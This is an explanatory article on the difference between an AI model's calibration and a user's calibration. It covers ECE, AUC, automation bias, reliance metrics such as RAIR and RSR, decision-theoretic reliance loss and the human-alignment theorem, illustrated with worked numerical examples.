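# Why well-calibrated AI can still be relied on badly: model calibration and user calibration

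## Two kinds of calibration and how a user can go wrong

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a source is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, an AI system that attaches a numerical *confidence score* to each answer is calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right, 60% of those it scores at 60% are right, and so on. An image classifier's score is usually the highest probability it assigns to any label, while a chatbot may write that it is "about 80% sure". Calibration matters because people can work around an AI system's mistakes more easily if they know where to expect them.

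People who use such a system also form their own idea of how often it is right, and that idea may have little to do with the scores. *Model calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. *User calibration* is how closely a person's confidence in the AI's answers matches how often those answers are right. An engineer can fix the model's scores without changing the user's beliefs.

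A person's trust in an AI can also differ from their reliance on it. *Trust* is their attitude or belief about how far they can depend on the AI, while *reliance* is whether they accept, check or reject its output. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

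### What a calibrated score promises

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the definition in a form that later papers have borrowed. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

In words: collect every case with the score $p$, and the share of right answers among them is $p$.

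Calibration describes averages, so a calibrated source must be wrong in 10% of the cases to which it gives 90%. If it were right in all of them, it would be underconfident. A confident mistake therefore does not prove bad calibration. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) searches for such mistakes in classifiers that have already gone through a calibration step, so badly scaled scores cannot explain the errors it finds.

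A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident on the questions a particular user asks. Suppose a model gives 700 answers at 90% confidence. Of these, 500 are to routine questions, where it is right 98% of the time, and 200 are to unusual ones, where it is right 70% of the time. It gets 490 plus 140 answers right, or 630 of 700, which is exactly 90%. But a user who works only on the unusual questions will see a 30% error rate, three times what the model's confidence implies. Calibration is defined over a whole population of cases, and Guo and colleagues assumed that the data used for calibration and the data the model is later used on come from the same population. When a user's cases come from a different population, the problem is a mismatch between the model and that user.

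No finite data set has enough cases at every exact score, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each of the bins $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

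If a model gives 700 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 300 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.10, or 0.07, where zero is perfect. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that estimators of ECE can be strongly biased and come in many variants, so a small difference between two published values may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

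Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be unhelpful. A model that is right on 81% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 81% has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help the user decide which answers to check. The scores lack *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Scores can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated model leaves its AUC unchanged but makes its calibration much worse.

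### A thousand answers

A constructed example shows how much still depends on the user even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The model answers 1,000 questions, 700 with 90% confidence and 300 with 60% confidence. It gets 70 of the 90% answers and 120 of the 60% answers wrong. (In a real sample, the first count would typically differ from 70 by about eight.) Its ECE is zero and its AUC is about 0.70. Three users receive the same answers with the same confidence scores.

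| What the user does | Errors left in the 700 | Errors left in the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Checks the 300 and catches 80% of their errors | 70 | 24 | 94 |
| Replaces the 300 with own answers, right 55% of the time | 70 | 135 | 205 |

The user who checks halves the errors, assuming that checking never makes a right answer wrong. Much of that gain comes from discrimination. If every answer had come with the same 81% confidence, the user could only have picked 300 at random to check. Those 300 would have contained about 57 errors, and catching 80% of them would have left 144 errors in total.

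The user who replaces the doubtful answers correctly reads the score as a warning, but misjudges how their own answers compare. Replacing answers that are 60% likely to be right helps only if the user is right more than 60% of the time on those same questions, and this user is right less often than that. The result is a net loss of 15 right answers. If the user's mistakes are independent of the model's, the replacements correct 66 of the model's 120 errors but introduce errors in 81 of the 180 answers it got right.

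None of the three concerns the 70 errors at 90%. Those errors have the same score as 630 right answers, so nobody can pick them out by the score alone, and a user with no other information cannot achieve appropriate reliance in the strict sense. The user can still follow a sensible policy, but whether a policy is sensible depends on how much time and effort checking takes and on what the user knows that the model does not.

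### Where the ideas come from

The user's side of the problem has a long history in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *The more you know* (2019), a paper on trust in automated driving, credits Muir's 1987 work with the idea of calibrated trust, which is that a person's trust should match what the system can really do. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance goes wrong, using *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. If one flight in 1,000 has a certain fault, and an alarm catches every such fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights, about ten alarms in eleven are false, and it is reasonable for a crew to learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also used the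 term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects human performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a user's apparent failure may have started with the people who installed the system.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) turned these ideas into the framework that much later research uses. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action, but other factors can intervene at each step, so an operator may trust the automation and still have no time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, as on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew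 failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of them, as in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

Lee and See also saw that it is not enough for trust to match capability on average. They used *resolution* to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, which is the human counterpart of discrimination. A user who gives the model in the example an 81% chance of being right on every question is calibrated overall but has no resolution. They used *specificity* for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

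Both users and researchers can blur these distinctions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 lay participants judged an AI's classifications of skin lesions and hardly distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI, though the concepts are distinct.

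Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that trust calibration presupposes that someone can say whether the AI's output was correct, and for many real decisions, where the goals and options are themselves unclear, nobody can. The objection is right, and it applies equally to model calibration, since without known answers nobody can count how often predictions made with 80% confidence came true. It limits how far findings about calibration extend to open-ended advice, but it does little to undermine the findings themselves, because they came from questions that had answers.

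The engineering side of calibration drew wide attention in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of 1998 design with a 110-layer one from 2016 on the same set of pictures. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They suggested, without claiming proof, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training keeps reducing the loss by making the network more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse. Later studies supported some of these results, but the results concern classifiers of that time and don't establish how well current systems are calibrated.

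Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant chosen on held-out data. Research on the method continues, as in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). Temperature scaling does not change the top-ranked answer, so it can bring a model's ECE close to zero without removing any errors. Any benefit has to come from how a person or system uses the score. Guo and colleagues wrote that humans have "a natural cognitive intuition for probabilities" and that good confidence estimates help establish trustworthiness with the user, but their experiments measured networks and did not test the claim about people.

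### How users go wrong

*Automation bias* is the failure researchers have discussed most. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it similarly, as over-reliance on automated output while discounting contradictory information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from *errors of commission*, in which a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary signs. People can over-rely on an aid even when they underestimate its reliability. Participants in Skitka's simulated flight task put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, and still followed most of its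 wrong directives.

A user who accepts a wrong answer at 90% confidence shows automation bias only if they ignored contrary evidence or didn't look for it when they easily could have. Without other evidence, accepting is the best policy, even though it means accepting the 70 errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Neither factor depends on how well the model's scores are calibrated.

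Under-reliance is the opposite failure, and the same people may be prone to both. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) compared two groups of their experiments. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether each showed a hidden soldier. When a detection program gave its answer first, the students erred on 27% of the slides that the program got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more misuse (over-reliance) than disuse (under-reliance). In the other experiments, the students answered before seeing the program's answer, and at the end chose whether their own record or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the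 reversal to the order in which the students saw the advice. That may well be right, but the students also made a different kind of decision, choosing once between whole records instead of judging each slide, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

As with the students who bet on themselves, every decision to rely on an AI also depends on *self-confidence*, a person's confidence in their own answer, which may be well or badly calibrated just as confidence in the AI may be. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists inaccurate estimates of the value of the automated or manual option among the causes of bad reliance. Someone who understands the AI perfectly can still go wrong by overestimating their own ability, as did the user who replaced AI answers that were 60% accurate with their own, which were 55% accurate. People can also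 underestimate themselves. A specialist who would get 75% of the doubtful questions right, but defers to the model out of modesty, ends up with 190 errors instead of 145.

*Misattribution* is harder to see because it happens after the answer has been given. A person takes credit for work or ability that came from the AI, or misremembers which of the two produced something. Related findings make this plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions moved toward the opinions it suggested. People can also remember checks that never took place. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Neither result is direct evidence of misattribution, because neither shows people claiming the AI's work as their own. If people do claim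 it, their later decisions would suffer. A user who counts the model's successes as personal ones will overrate their own accuracy and be quicker to overrule the model the next time it gives a 60%.

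## How researchers measure the user apart from the model

When people make mistakes with an AI system, the mistakes alone do not show whether the model's confidence or the user's was at fault. Researchers can investigate this by applying the same test to both. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants never saw the probability that the model assigned to the answer. The researchers then computed ECE and AUC for both the model's confidence and the participants' confidence.

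The *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap* are the differences between the two sets of results:

$$\text{calibration gap}=\text{ECE}_{\text{user}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap}=\text{AUC}_{\text{model}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{user}}$$

The user's ECE has the same formula as the model's, except that the bins group answers by the user's confidence. With $c_i$ for the confidence in a right answer and $c_j$ for the confidence in a wrong one, AUC is:

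$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i>c_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(c_i=c_j)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the second term, which would give someone who is equally sure of everything an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.)

In the thousand-answer example, the model's ECE is zero and its AUC is about 0.70. A user who is 90% sure of every answer, when 810 are right, has an ECE of 0.09. Their AUC is 0.5 because they rate every answer the same. The calibration gap is therefore 0.09 and the discrimination gap about 0.20. Another user exaggerates the model's scores, treating 90% as 100% and 60% as 50%. This user's ECE is 0.10, slightly worse than the first user's, but their AUC is about 0.70 and they still know which 300 answers most need checking.

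The gap can be zero even when the user is badly calibrated. If a model is overconfident and a user believes its scores exactly, the two ECEs are equal, so researchers need to report both values as well as the difference. Pooling people can also hide errors. Each participant in the study by Steyvers and colleagues rated only 40 answers, so the researchers computed ECE for whole groups. If one person says 80% about answers that are correct 60% of the time, and another says 80% about the same number of answers, all of them correct, the pair looks perfectly calibrated.

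The choice of questions also affects how well calibrated a user appears. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spanned the model's confidence levels, and as a result GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly. Someone whose confidence matched the model's usual accuracy could look overconfident on such a set.

### What people do with advice

ECE and AUC describe what a user believes, and a user may not act on those beliefs. The simplest measures of behaviour count how often people go along with the AI. *Agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the AI's. *Switch fraction*, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, applies only where the user's first answer differed from the AI's:

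$$\text{switch fraction}=\frac{\text{answers changed to match the AI's}}{\text{answers that first differed from the AI's}}$$

Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that went further and measured appropriate reliance. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which checks only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. On a yes/no question, this amounts to checking whether the final answer was right, so a user who never looked at the advice would be credited with appropriate reliance whenever their own answer was right.

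Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. They counted only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed in correctness. If the two agreed, the researchers could not tell whether the person had relied on the AI or on themselves.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
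|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
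| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |

The counted cases give two rates, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{N(\text{first wrong, AI right, final right})}{N(\text{first wrong, AI right})}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{N(\text{first right, AI wrong, final right})}{N(\text{first right, AI wrong})}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the AI's correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the AI's advice is wrong. A perfect user would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone can in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

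Suppose the 1,000 questions are yes/no questions and the user answers each one before seeing the model's answer. The user and the model are both right on 690, both wrong on 70, and disagree on 240. In 120 of the disagreements, the model scored its answer at 90%, and it is right in 80 of them. In the other 120, it scored its answer at 60%, and it is right in 40. The user and the model would each get 810 right alone.

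| What the user does on disagreements | Final answers right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 810 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always switches | 810 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches on a random half | 810 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switches only when the score is 90% | 850 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Agreement and switching rates cannot distinguish a user who switches at random from one who uses the model's confidence score, but RAIR and RSR can when used together. They add up to 1 for anyone who switches equally often on right and wrong advice. Any excess over 1 is how much more often the user switches on right advice than on wrong advice.

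Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews shown. When the AI gave no explanations, participants switched to its answer on 29.6% of the right advice (RAIR) and kept their own answer on 71.9% of the wrong advice (RSR). The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who switched 30% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong, would have had an RSR of 70%. The participants switched on 28.1% of the wrong advice, almost as often as on the right advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

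When the AI also highlighted the words behind its judgement, the rates were 38.9% and 69.5%, so the difference in switching grew to about eight points. Even so, people may have been more willing to change their wrong first answers because they were less sure of them, not because they understood the AI better.

An explanation can also push the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A single score that combines the two rates can hide these opposing effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that people got better at telling right advice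 from wrong. This can happen when most of the advice is right, because following more of it then raises the score.

### Automation bias as an odds ratio

Cabitza and colleagues proposed another pair of measures in 2023, which Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used in a study of logic puzzles. One is for automation bias (AB) and the other for *conservatism bias* (CB), the tendency to reject right advice:

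$$\text{AB}=\frac{\text{odds}(\text{first right, AI wrong, final wrong})}{\text{odds}(\text{first right, AI wrong, final right})}$$

$$\text{CB}=\frac{\text{odds}(\text{first wrong, AI right, final wrong})}{\text{odds}(\text{first wrong, AI right, final right})}$$

The odds of a pattern are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. An AB above 1 means that people whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. A CB above 1 means that people whose first answer was wrong rejected right advice more often than they took it.

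The user who switches at random has an AB and a CB of 1. The user who follows the score gives up 40 right answers after wrong advice and keeps 80. With odds taken over all 1,000 questions, this user's AB is (40/960) ÷ (80/920), or about 0.48, and the CB is the same.

These ratios use the same cases as RSR and RAIR. When the patterns are rare, AB is close to (1 − RSR)/RSR, so it mostly gives the same information on a different scale. For someone who always gives in, AB has no finite value, while RSR is zero.

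The name "automation bias" also implies more than the ratio can show. AB measures how often users abandon a right answer after wrong advice, but not whether they ignored contrary evidence.

Fregosi and colleagues also tried to include some of the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. Their measure of appropriate reliance adds up four probabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{AR}={}&P(\text{final right, AI wrong})\\&+P(\text{first wrong, AI right, final right})\\&+P(\text{all three right, confidence rises})\\&+P(\text{all three wrong, confidence falls})\end{aligned}$$

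This method relies on the fact that advice can change people's confidence without changing their answer. But participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale, so someone who starts at the top cannot go higher. If that person and the AI are both right, the case adds nothing to the score, even though the person has done nothing wrong.

### Comparison with an ideal user

All the behavioural measures so far are based on outcomes, so a sensible decision can count as a mistake because of bad luck. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this can lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in several such studies, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

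Their solution is to compare real users with an ideal user who has the same information. The *reliance level* $\gamma$ is the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. Four scores then locate the loss:

- $R_0$, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies: always using the AI's answer or always using one's own.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal user who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one.
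- $R^m(\gamma)$ is the expected score of an ideal user who must follow the AI as often as the real user does, but chooses the best cases in which to do so.
- $B$ is the real user's score.

The most that combining the two sources can add is $\Delta=R-R_0$, and the losses are fractions of it:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m(\gamma)-B}{\Delta}$$

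Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Discrimination loss depends on whether the AI's answer is better than the user's own, whereas AUC depends only on whether it is right.

In the yes/no example, the baseline is 810 right answers. An ideal user who knows only the scores and both answers gets 850 right by switching to the model's answer in the 120 disagreements scored at 90%. The users who always or never switch each have a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. The user who switches at random has the ideal reliance level, and so has no reliance loss but a discrimination loss of 1. All three get 810 right, but the first two need to change how often they follow the model, while the third needs to change which disagreements they follow it on.

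Guo, Wu and colleagues used the method to re-examine three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but found that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. If that is right, telling people to trust the AI less overall would have helped them little.

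Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by combining the participants' answers with the AI's. Their failure to beat the AI is therefore weak evidence that they relied on it badly.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on what researchers assume the ideal user could know. When every case is different, researchers cannot tell from the data how often an answer would be right in identical cases. For their main results, Guo, Wu and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect gives the ideal user the answer key. In the yes/no example, that user would get 930 right. Someone who used the scores perfectly would then have a discrimination loss of 80/120, or 0.67, despite making no avoidable mistake. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups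 similar cases, so the pattern is more credible than the exact size of the losses.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and only some of them answered before seeing the AI's prediction. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the re-analysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the reliance that researchers want to measure, which is a problem for every measure that needs one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer, so the results of those 20 may not carry over to people who see the AI's answer straight away.

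### Why trust ratings and behaviour disagree

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI, but the answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR was nine points higher with explanations, while average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

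A trust questionnaire usually asks about the system as a whole, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked about trust once, after 16 decisions. They also point out that a person can follow an adviser they distrust because no better option exists, or reject one piece of advice from an adviser they trust. Perceived risk also influences the decision. Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show that either was appropriate, since people could trust a bad system and follow it to the same degree.

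Using behaviour to measure trust also fails. Benk and Sokol (October 2026) object to treating trust calibration and appropriate reliance as the same thing. In their account, trust calibration concerns whether the AI is trustworthy enough to be given a decision, and delegating is only one of the decision-maker's options. A hiker at a fork in the fog, for example, could follow an AI's advice, wait for the fog to lift or turn back. Suppose the AI correctly identifies the shorter path, and the hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm and is injured. The advice was correct, but that does not settle whether the hiker made a good decision.

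A user's trust in a model can be calibrated even when her reliance on it is poor. A specialist may know exactly how often the model is right but underestimate her own ability, and so defer to it on questions she could answer better. A researcher who only counted how often she follows the AI would mistake her problem for too much trust in the model.

Benk and Sokol also criticize the decision-theoretic method, arguing that it works only once the decision problem is settled. This is a fair limit on the method, which Guo, Wu and colleagues themselves restrict to a choice between two recommendations.

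### Varying the two calibrations separately

Even with better measures, researchers would need to vary model calibration and user calibration independently in an experiment to establish which one causes better decisions.

Suppose everyone sees the same 1,000 answers, but half see calibrated scores of 90% and 60%, and the other half see inflated scores of 98% and 80%. The inflation raises the model's ECE from zero to about 0.12 and leaves its accuracy and AUC unchanged. Within each half, some participants first practise with feedback on how often answers at each score are right, and the rest practise without it. Those who get feedback on inflated scores can learn that answers scored 98% are right 90% of the time, which makes them well calibrated even though the model isn't.

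If inflated scores do harm only because people take them at face value, they should harm participants who received no feedback and leave the others largely unaffected. If they harm both groups equally, learning what the scores mean is not enough to protect people. Randomly assigning feedback doesn't guarantee that it changes people's beliefs about the scores, so researchers would have to compute each group's expected calibration error (ECE) to confirm that it did. They would also need to record people's confidence in their own first answers, because feedback might change that too.

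Ventura and colleagues came close to this design in their study of skin lesions. They combined five introductions to the AI with five sets of 15 cases on which its performance differed. The set of cases explained much more of the variation in people's judgements than the introduction did. But the sets differed in the AI's accuracy as well as its scores. Participants also only rated the AI's predictions, so the study measured their beliefs about the AI and not their reliance on it.

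Fregosi and colleagues measured decisions, but they varied only the AI's confidence and not the user's calibration. They labelled individual answers as calibrated if they were right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated in the opposite cases. Confidence therefore separated right from wrong answers perfectly in the calibrated set (an AUC of 1), and was always higher for wrong answers than for right ones in the miscalibrated set (an AUC of 0). Because AUC changed along with calibration, either could have caused a difference in people's decisions.

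## What theory proves about calibrated confidence and good decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a perfectly sensible user with a perfectly calibrated AI can be unable to reach the best decisions. Their proof uses a mathematical model of yes/no decisions about yes/no outcomes. They wanted to explain why people sometimes decide better with exaggerated confidence scores than with calibrated ones.

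### A sensible user and a calibrated AI

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give a patient a drug. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient would benefit and 0 if not. The doctor forms her own confidence $H$ that the patient would benefit, then sees the AI's confidence $B$ that the patient would benefit, before deciding. A $B$ of 0.4 therefore amounts to answering "no" with 60% confidence. $H$ takes only a few levels, such as low and high, because behavioural studies suggest that people's confidence comes in a few distinct steps. The doctor and the AI both use the patient's records, so she may count some evidence twice, but she may also know things that the AI does not.

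Let $u(t,y)$ be the value of decision $t$ (1 for treating, 0 for not treating) when the outcome is $y$. Missing a treatment that would have helped costs $k_1=u(1,1)-u(0,1)$, and giving one that does not help costs $k_0=u(0,0)-u(1,0)$. Treating is the better choice when the chance of benefit is above a threshold $c$:

$$c=\frac{k_0}{k_0+k_1}$$

If all right decisions are equally good and all wrong ones equally bad, $c$ is 0.5. If an unnecessary treatment does more harm than a missed one, $c$ is higher.

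A policy is *monotone* if higher confidence never counts against treating. If the doctor would treat a patient when both confidences are 0.7, she would also treat when both are 0.8 and nothing else has changed. In symbols, with $\pi(h,b)$ for her decision at confidences $h$ and $b$:

$$\pi(h,b)\le\pi(h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker who follows such a policy rational. They prove in Theorem 3 that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone policy does worse on average than the best policy based on $H$ and $B$, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the outcome never becomes less likely as the human's confidence rises. The theorem does not establish how common these situations are.

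### Four kinds of patient

A constructed example shows how this can happen. Four combinations of $H$ and $B$ are equally common, and the chance that the patient would benefit is:

| | AI's confidence 0.4 | AI's confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence low | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Doctor's confidence high | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The AI is calibrated because 0.65 and 0.15 average 0.40, and 0.30 and 0.90 average 0.60. Overall, patients also benefit more often when the doctor's confidence is high (52.5%) than when it is low (47.5%).

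These numbers could arise if the AI sees only a blood test and the doctor goes by the patient's symptoms, feeling confident when they are strong. Patients with strong symptoms tend to respond well to the drug if they have one test result and poorly if they have the other. The AI gives the exact chance of benefit for each test result, so no AI limited to the blood test could give more accurate probabilities. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that the problem can arise even with an AI this good, because the doctor's confidence can still differ between patients who look identical to the AI.

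If all mistakes are equally bad, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | When the doctor treats | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | Both confidences low, or both high | 77.5% |
| Best monotone | Both confidences high | 70% |
| Follow the AI | AI's confidence is 0.6 | 60% |
| Follow her own view | Her confidence is high | 52.5% |

The problem arises with the patients to whom the AI gives 0.4. Overall, 40% of them benefit from treatment, but the rate is 65% when the doctor's confidence is low and 15% when it is high. A monotone policy can treat both groups, neither group or only the patients she is confident about. If she treats both, she would do better to stop treating the patients she is confident about. If she treats neither, she would do better to treat the ones she is doubtful about. If she treats only those she is confident about, she would do better to treat only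 the others. The general proof uses the same three cases and needs only one such reversal anywhere in the table.

The doctor in this example has no bias towards deferring to the AI, ignoring it or overrating herself. She can also have perfect user calibration, because the AI's answer is right 60% of the time at both scores and she may believe exactly that. Both expected calibration errors and the calibration gap are then zero, but she still loses 7.5 percentage points. The usual measures of reliance wouldn't detect the loss either, because it comes entirely from patients for whom both confidences are low, where she and the AI both lean towards "no" and agree. The ideal user described by Guo, Wu and colleagues, who picks the better of the two answers, would also get 70%.

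The word "rational" is open to objection, because a statistician who knew the four probabilities would be irrational not to use the non-monotone policy and get 77.5%. The theorem is therefore about people who don't know how the two confidences interact and naturally assume that more confidence is a better sign. That describes most users of a new system, though they may learn otherwise with experience.

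The loss also depends on the stakes. If needless treatment is harmful enough that $c$ is 0.7, the best policy is to treat only when both confidences are high. That policy is monotone, so the same doctor and AI lose nothing. A reversal worsens decisions only when the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then identified a condition that rules out the problem. *Human-alignment* is the property that the outcome never becomes less likely when the AI's and the user's confidence in it both stay the same or rise. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest violation. With $p(h,b)$ for the chance that the outcome is 1 at confidences $h$ and $b$, it is

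$$\max_{h\le h',\,b\le b'}\;\bigl[p(h,b)-p(h',b')\bigr].$$

For the four kinds of patient, it is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. With perfect alignment, it is zero, and some monotone policy is as good as any policy based on $H$ and $B$.

Alignment can also be approximate. An AI is *α-aligned* if, after setting aside up to a share $\alpha/2$ of the cases at each level of the user's confidence, no violation among the rest is larger than $\alpha$. Theorem 5 limits what a sensible user then has to lose. For the best policy $\pi^*$ and some monotone policy $\pi$:

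$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]\;\le\;\alpha\Bigl(k_1+\tfrac32\,k_0\Bigr)$$

As before, $k_1$ is the loss from a missed treatment and $k_0$ the loss from a needless one. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the limit is $2.5\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.02 guarantees a loss of at most 5 percentage points. For the four kinds of patient, taking the maximum alignment error as $\alpha$ gives a limit of 125 points, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100, while the real loss is 7.5. The theorem's guarantee is therefore useful mainly when alignment is nearly perfect.

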